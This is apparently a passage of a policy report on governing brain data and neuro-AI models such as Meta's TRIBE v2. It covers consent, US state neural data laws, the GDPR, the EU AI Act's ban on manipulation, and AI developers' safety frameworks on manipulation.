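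Wearables could make EEG samples much larger if millions of people one day own headsets, but click data would grow just as fast, because headset users also watch videos and buy things. EEG also has trouble picking up activity in the brain's deep reward areas. *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* notes that few studies have used EEG for this purpose. *Perspective-taking in video advertising*, an exploratory study, recommends using EEG to supplement viewers' own reports and advises against judging an advert by EEG alone. Even MindPilot, which uses EEG to steer an image generator, relied on people's own ratings when the goal was to make them feel happier.

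The best argument for using brain data is that brain responses can reveal what people cannot or will not report. The pooled analysis supports this, because brain activity predicted large-scale success even after accounting for what participants said. But clicks and purchases do not depend on self-reports either. Someone who is embarrassed to admit liking a gambling advert may still click on it, and the platform records the click.

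Brain data would have a clearer advantage where behaviour is hidden. In a secret ballot, a campaign can see how a district voted but not how one person did, so it has to rely on polls, in which people may conceal their preferences. But the outcomes in the neuroforecasting studies above are mostly sales, clicks, donations and views, so a campaign could not assume that the same brain measures would predict a vote.

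## Laws and checks on brain data, training and use

Before a company could use a brain model to influence anyone, researchers would have to record volunteers' brains, share the recordings, train a model and release it. The strongest checks come at the recording stage, where an ethics committee can stop a study and a volunteer can refuse to take part. The people whom the model might influence have much less protection. Most will never have had their brains recorded, so laws that give people control over their own brain data do not help them.

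### What volunteers agree to

University researchers need an ethics committee's approval before they scan anyone, and each volunteer signs a consent form. The committee weighs the risks to the volunteers, such as discomfort or a leak of their data. Under US federal rules, committees should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so they have no duty to ask whether the recordings could one day help someone design manipulative adverts.

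Protection weakens further once the recordings leave the laboratory. Neuroscientists often remove the names and post the data in open archives so that others can check and extend their work. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* points out that US health-privacy rules and ethics review depend on where the data came from, and no longer apply once it has been released this way. Under the federal research rules, a later team that cannot trace the recordings to anyone generally does not need an ethics committee's approval to use them.

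An archive from Temple University Hospital holds EEG recordings from more than 14,000 patients. Developers have used it to train several leading brain foundation models, which learn from unlabelled recordings. Emotiv, which sells headsets and works in neuromarketing, trained a brain foundation model on the hospital's recordings and its own data.

Whether consent to research covers a commercial model depends on the wording of the consent form and any agreement attached to the dataset. Some of these documents forbid attempts to identify the patients, while others allow any future research on health and disease, or even commercial use. Broad wording used to matter less, because a model needed labelled data, and recordings labelled for seizures were useful mainly for detecting seizures. A foundation model needs no labels, so the same recordings can contribute to almost any product. The paper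 gives the example of a surveillance firm that adapts an openly released medical model to monitor employees' stress.

Reusing research material for purposes that participants did not expect has caused harm before. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples that they understood were for diabetes research, but scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University settled the resulting dispute in 2010.

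The paper proposes that new consent forms tell volunteers about general-purpose training and possible commercial uses. Developers should avoid older datasets whose contributors never considered such training, unless they obtain further authorisation or have a strong justification. When developers combine datasets, the strictest consent terms should apply to all of them. But under this last rule, a single restrictive dataset could prevent the commercial use of a model that detects epilepsy, and researchers may be unable to contact patients recorded twenty years ago for new consent.

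None of these proposals is binding. Volunteers also can't bring the copyright claims that authors and photographers have brought against AI companies, because a brain recording is not a creative work. Property law is unlikely to help either. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a patient did not own cells that doctors had removed from his body and used to develop a profitable cell line.

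Removing names may not keep contributors anonymous. A headset company that trained a model on both a hospital archive and its customers' recordings might be able to work out that a customer had taken part in an epilepsy study. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on some brain-imaging models and EEG classifiers, but not yet on brain foundation models.

### Headset customers and the Chilean case

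Companies that sell headsets usually collect brain data under terms of service, without an ethics review. In 2024, the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit organisation in New York, reviewed the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) reports that nearly all of them had complete control over the data their users provided, and most could use or sell it as they pleased. Some companies may keep recordings after a customer deletes their account.

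The best-known legal challenge by a customer over brain data comes from Chile, which amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought an Emotiv headset and sued the company over its handling of his brain recordings. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Emotiv had argued that it could keep anonymised data for research, but the court held that accepting a product's terms did not amount to consent to scientific research.

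The ruling protected one customer who knew what the company held and had the means to sue. It did not establish what should happen to a model already trained on his recordings. Deleting a recording doesn't remove its effect on a model's weights, so the developer may have to retrain the model without it.

### US state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law and no federal law specifically about neural data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025). Some states protect neural data by adding it to their existing privacy laws. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five such states in July 2026, and Delaware became the sixth in September. Four of the six laws are in force as of December 2026.

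| State | In force from | Notable feature of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Covers data used, or intended for use, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Excludes anything inferred from nonneural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | Added to a genetic privacy law |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Covers only the central nervous system |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Also covers inferences that reveal sensitive data |
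| Vermont | January 2028 | Treats neural data as sensitive |

These differences could decide whether a product is covered. Colorado's wording may leave out a headset that scores boredom, as long as nobody uses the data to identify the wearer. Connecticut's definition leaves out the peripheral nervous system (the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord), according to the law firm Finnegan. A wristband that picks up nerve signals to the muscles, like the one Meta has developed, would probably fall outside Connecticut's definition but inside California's. However, California's extra protection applies only when a company collects or processes the data to infer characteristics about someone, according to *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025).

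Delaware's law is stronger in several ways. Companies must get opt-in consent before processing neural data, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). They may sell sensitive data only if the customer consents and the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for. They must keep a record of that consent for five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

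Vermont passed two relevant laws in 2026. S.71, a general privacy law, requires consent for processing neural data and a written assessment of the risks. It has exceptions for public-interest research and for improving a company's own products, and a headset maker might use the product exception to justify training a model. H.814 recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy", including protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions critical to personality. That right comes closer to addressing manipulation than anything in the other states' laws. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* points out that H.814 does not define neurotechnology and gives companies no specific duties.

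The law firm Cooley (2026) surveyed nine neural data bills introduced in six states in the first weeks of the year. H.814 went further as introduced than in its later version. It used the term "conscious bypass", required companies to delete neural data after a user withdrew consent, and let individuals sue. An Alabama bill would ban marketing to people based on their neural data, but appears to allow this if the company gives notice and a chance to refuse. A California bill would ban employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data.

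In Congress, the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study the risks and gaps in the law and report within a year. It would not regulate companies directly. Three Democratic senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, according to U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025). PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, a page that tracks the bill, lists it as still in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

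The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Several senators asked it in April 2025 to use that power to protect neural data, but by July it had not replied, according to Arnold & Porter (2025).

### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention brain data, but a brain recording that someone can link to a person counts as personal data. If it reveals something about the person's health, it falls into a special category that companies may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. It is less clear how the GDPR treats an EEG recording that a game uses only to estimate concentration, because an epilepsy specialist might find signs of illness in the same recording.

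The regulation allows scientists to reuse data collected for another purpose if they apply safeguards, and its definition of research includes privately funded work. A company may therefore qualify if it trains a model to study the brain, but it would have a weaker case if it trained the same model to rank adverts. The rules are harder to apply when a research model later becomes a product.

Organisations must also assess the risks before they process sensitive data on a large scale. If an organisation finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection regulator, which can forbid the processing. This is the closest European law comes to a veto over training on brain data. However, it depends on the organisation recognising the risk, and a team using public recordings of volunteers watching a sitcom may not consider the risk high enough to report.

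The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines on neural data. A September 2025 draft has sections on inferences about mental states and on limits to using neural data in marketing and profiling. Such guidelines can shape how regulators read existing law, but they do not create new offences.

### The release of TRIBE v2

In practice, little of this applies to training a model such as Meta's TRIBE v2. Its training recordings came from four research datasets, so ethics committees had reviewed the studies and volunteers had completed them before Meta's project began. No law appears to have required Meta to notify those volunteers, test whether the model could help someone manipulate viewers, or get a regulator's approval.

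Several rules come close:

- Connecticut requires companies' privacy notices to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. TRIBE v2 uses a language model to process words, but it is not one itself.
- Vermont's S.71 has what Koley Jessen's *Vermont Becomes 24th State to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* calls an AI training disclaimer requirement. It takes effect in 2028.
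- California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data when they release a system. It is unclear whether predicted brain activity counts as the "synthetic content" that this law covers.
- The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply them mainly to large models that generate language, images or video, whereas TRIBE v2 outputs predicted brain activity.

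Even the rules on this list that apply before release are about disclosure, and none would have given an official the power to stop the training. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* criticises it for focusing on how people use AI systems rather than how developers train them.

Meta published the model's weights and code under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. To run the model, a user needs an account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and permission to download the Llama language model, according to the documentation of the Brain Encoding Response Generator, a library of encoding models. These steps identify an account but don't check what the user plans to do.

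The non-commercial licence would probably stop a careful advertising agency. It would be less of an obstacle to a political campaign or a government, because propaganda is not necessarily commercial and the licence doesn't restrict manipulation itself. It also doesn't bind Meta, which owns the work and can use it outside the terms it offers to others. Meta's commercial use would still depend on the datasets' terms and on privacy law.

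The licence is also difficult to enforce. NeuralPrint, a third-party website, describes TRIBE v2 as the foundation model behind its predictions of brain activity. Meta could object if a site like this charged advertisers, but it would first have to find out. An agency that ran the model privately and published only the best-scoring clip would leave almost no evidence. The volunteers who provided the brain data are not parties to the licence and could not enforce it.

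Meta could instead have kept the weights private and let people send videos to its servers, where it could have refused suspicious requests, such as ten thousand versions of one gambling advert. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* recommends this kind of controlled access when a model's risks are uncertain. But open weights made it easier for outsiders to check the model, as Sahu and Pandey did with YouTube videos. The case for open release is reasonable given how little evidence there is of commercial value, but Meta cannot recall the weights if the evidence changes.

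### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act contains the law most directly aimed at manipulation. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. A regulator would have to show that:

1. the system used such a technique;
2. its aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
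3. it caused them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
4. that decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A video service that used a brain model to sell running shoes would probably not do enough harm to be banned, even if it tricked every viewer. If it promoted gambling to people who were trying to stop, the harm could be significant, and a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or social and economic situation might also apply. The third condition would still be hard to prove, because the expected effect of choosing clips with a brain model is small and no individual viewer could show that they would have kept their money if they had seen a different clip. A regulator might have a better chance of proving it with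 the company's own randomised tests, if it could obtain them.

The law's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of subliminal influence. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a headset-controlled game that secretly trains players' brains to reveal sensitive information such as bank details. The harm in that example is the theft of information rather than a changed preference.

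Chiurco and colleagues criticise Article 5 for allowing too much subliminal influence, because it covers only techniques that lead people into potentially harmful decisions. They describe the threshold fairly, and a lower one would protect more people, but it would also be harder to apply. Music in shops and flattering photographs influence customers in ways they rarely notice, and under the preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

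### Emotion recognition at work and in school

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban took effect on the same date and applies whether or not the system causes harm. An employer who used headsets to find out which staff were unhappy would break it even if nobody lost a job. Software that detects tiredness in a pilot is more likely to be allowed, because it serves safety and because the Act doesn't treat physical states such as fatigue as emotions.

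Outside work and school, emotion recognition remains legal. The Act classes it as high-risk and requires testing, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027. A separate duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating does not depend on the high-risk rules.

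Under the AI Act's definition, an emotion recognition system must use biometric data from the person whose emotion it infers. A game that reads its player's EEG could meet this definition, but a service that chooses clips with a model trained on volunteers' brain recordings would not, because it takes no measurement from the viewer. The Act's main protection against such offline design, the route that could reach the most people, is therefore its general ban on manipulation, which has a demanding harm test.

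### Medical-device rules

Regulation is much stricter for brain implants. In the United States, researchers need permission from both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ethics committee before they test a high-risk implant in patients. The manufacturer must later show that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its stated purpose, and it could not openly ask the FDA to approve an implant meant to make people buy more of a product.

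The FDA's checks are weakest after it approves a device. Major software changes normally need a new review, but manufacturers of AI-enabled devices can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for certain changes, which then don't need one. Such a plan could usefully let a depression implant get better at detecting symptoms, but it would have to be narrow enough to prevent the manufacturer from changing what the implant is meant to achieve.

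Consumer devices receive less scrutiny. The FDA generally does not review low-risk products sold for relaxation or focus if the companies selling them make no medical claims. In the European Union, the medical-device rules also cover some equipment without a medical purpose, including devices that stimulate the brain through the skull with electric currents or magnetic fields. The list of such equipment does not mention ultrasound, so a company selling an ultrasound headset purely for enjoyment might argue that the rules did not apply. The European Institute of Bioethics wants the European Commission to take a precautionary approach to brain interfaces as it revises the rules, and to distinguish treatment from enhancement.

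### International advice

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology*, adopted in November 2025, is the broadest international text on the subject. It asks member states to take whatever legislative or other steps are needed to put its principles into practice, but governments that ignore it face no penalty.

In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published *Governing neuro-AI*, a statement that deals more directly with AI. The group argues that rules about individuals' data are too narrow, and asks governments to look at the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices that collects and uses brain data. It is concerned that such systems could infer hidden mental states, personalise influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback. It acknowledges that many of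 these abilities are unevenly developed, and asks for regulation proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations. They include protecting both brain data and the inferences drawn from them, developing brain foundation models responsibly, and checking whether existing EU law is adequate. The Commission does not have to follow this advice.

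Voluntary schemes are less advanced. The International Brain Initiative, a network of brain research projects, planned to circulate a draft toolkit on governing brain data in September 2026, according to its *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data*. The European Brain Council is preparing to pilot a seal for responsible neurotechnology companies. The seal may help careful companies advertise their standards, but those that intend to manipulate their customers are unlikely to apply for it.

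### AI companies' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them, but they have treated manipulation differently. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would deal with the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for manipulation. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

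The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. Its section on these risks applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A model as small as TRIBE v2 would fall far below that threshold.

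Most of the companies' published tests use conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, for example, measures how talking with a language model affects people. OpenAI also tested audio in 2024, before it released GPT-4o. More than 3,800 people in the United States heard political messages or spoke with a voice model, and the AI was less persuasive than a human speaker. None of these companies appears to have published a test of images or videos optimised with a brain model.

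The omission is understandable, since conversation has produced much larger measured effects on opinion. But testing models separately could miss a problem that appears only when someone combines them. A video generator might pass its tests, and an encoding model might seem harmless because it outputs only predicted brain activity. Someone could use them together to search for clips that neither would produce alone. Developers of video generators could check for this by including a public brain model in their tests.

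### Raw signals and inferences

Marcello Ienca, an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, and Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, told Scientific American that the state laws wrongly concentrate on raw brain data. Companies could still combine brain data with other digital records, infer someone's mental health or political loyalties, and sell those inferences to people who want to manipulate that person.

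California's definition shows where the uncertainty lies. It covers information generated by measuring the nervous system, but not information inferred from anything else.

| Information | Neural data in California? |
|---|---|
| EEG from a headset | Yes |
| A mood score calculated from that EEG | Unclear |
| A mood guessed from heart rate or facial expression | No |
| A model's prediction for a typical viewer | No |

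The third row matters because other signals can partly substitute for brain recordings. Wei and colleagues' chatbot, for instance, used heart rate and pupil size. An Illinois bill that Cooley describes expressly excludes pupil dilation from neurotechnology data. A company can avoid a law that restricts EEG but not pupil tracking by switching sensors.

Delaware law treats inferences as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal a sensitive category of data. The MIND Act would have the FTC study "other related data", such as physiological or behavioural information that can reveal mental states. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* notes that some state proposals include information derived from behaviour, while others exclude it.

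A definition can also be too broad. Almost everything people do reflects brain activity, so a law that covered every clue to a mental state would cover typing speed, music choices and the time someone spends looking at a photograph. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) examines the differences among the first four states' definitions. One solution is to regulate inferences about mental states by their content and use, whatever data they come from. For example, a rule against exploiting signs of addiction to sell gambling would apply whether those signs came from an EEG headset or a betting history.

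Even a law that covered inferences would be hard to apply to the table's last row, a prediction for a typical viewer. The prediction contains no information about any particular person, so nobody can demand its deletion or withdraw consent. If a service adjusted it to one user's viewing history, it would become personal data, and people in Europe or Delaware would have a stronger claim.

Farahany and her colleagues have proposed that developers of brain interfaces should owe their users a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the users' best interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client. This would deal with manipulation more directly than consent forms do, because a company could not excuse a harmful feature by saying the user had agreed to it. The duty would cover people who use a headset or an implant, but not someone who only watches a video that a brain model helped to choose.

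### New rights for the mind

Some scholars want to go beyond data law and recognise "neurorights", new human rights to mental privacy, mental integrity and similar protections. Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a set in 2017, and the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues made a similar call the same year. Older concepts may not be enough. Chiurco and colleagues argue that much existing ethics and law assumes a rational person who knows what is happening, whereas neurotechnology can act on processes outside awareness, as with the patient whose depression implant delivered pulses too weak to feel.

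Opponents reply that existing rights already cover the mind. International law protects privacy and freedom of thought, and the protection is absolute for holding a thought, though not for acting on it. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* argues that the debate seems to be coming to an end. It cites reports for the United Nations and the European Parliament that found no evident need for new rights, and notes that the Neurorights Foundation has removed the call for them from its website. However, courts have rarely had to decide how freedom of thought applies to the use of a device or an algorithm, so the existing right is largely untested.

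Joseph Fins, a physician and ethicist who works with people who have severe brain injuries, warned in 2022 that Chile's reform could hold back technology that might restore patients' ability to communicate. A vague right to mental integrity could make a hospital's lawyers wary of an implant designed to change brain activity. Consent and an exception for treatment would reduce this problem, but many of these patients cannot consent for themselves.

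Experience so far favours specific duties over general declarations. Vermont's new right has no definitions or enforcement mechanism, while its ordinary privacy law will require consent and let the attorney general sue companies. Chile's constitutional amendment helped Girardi win, but the court also relied on an existing law about consent to research. A new right might still help judges in cases that no specific law covers, such as a software update that gradually changes what an implant patient wants.
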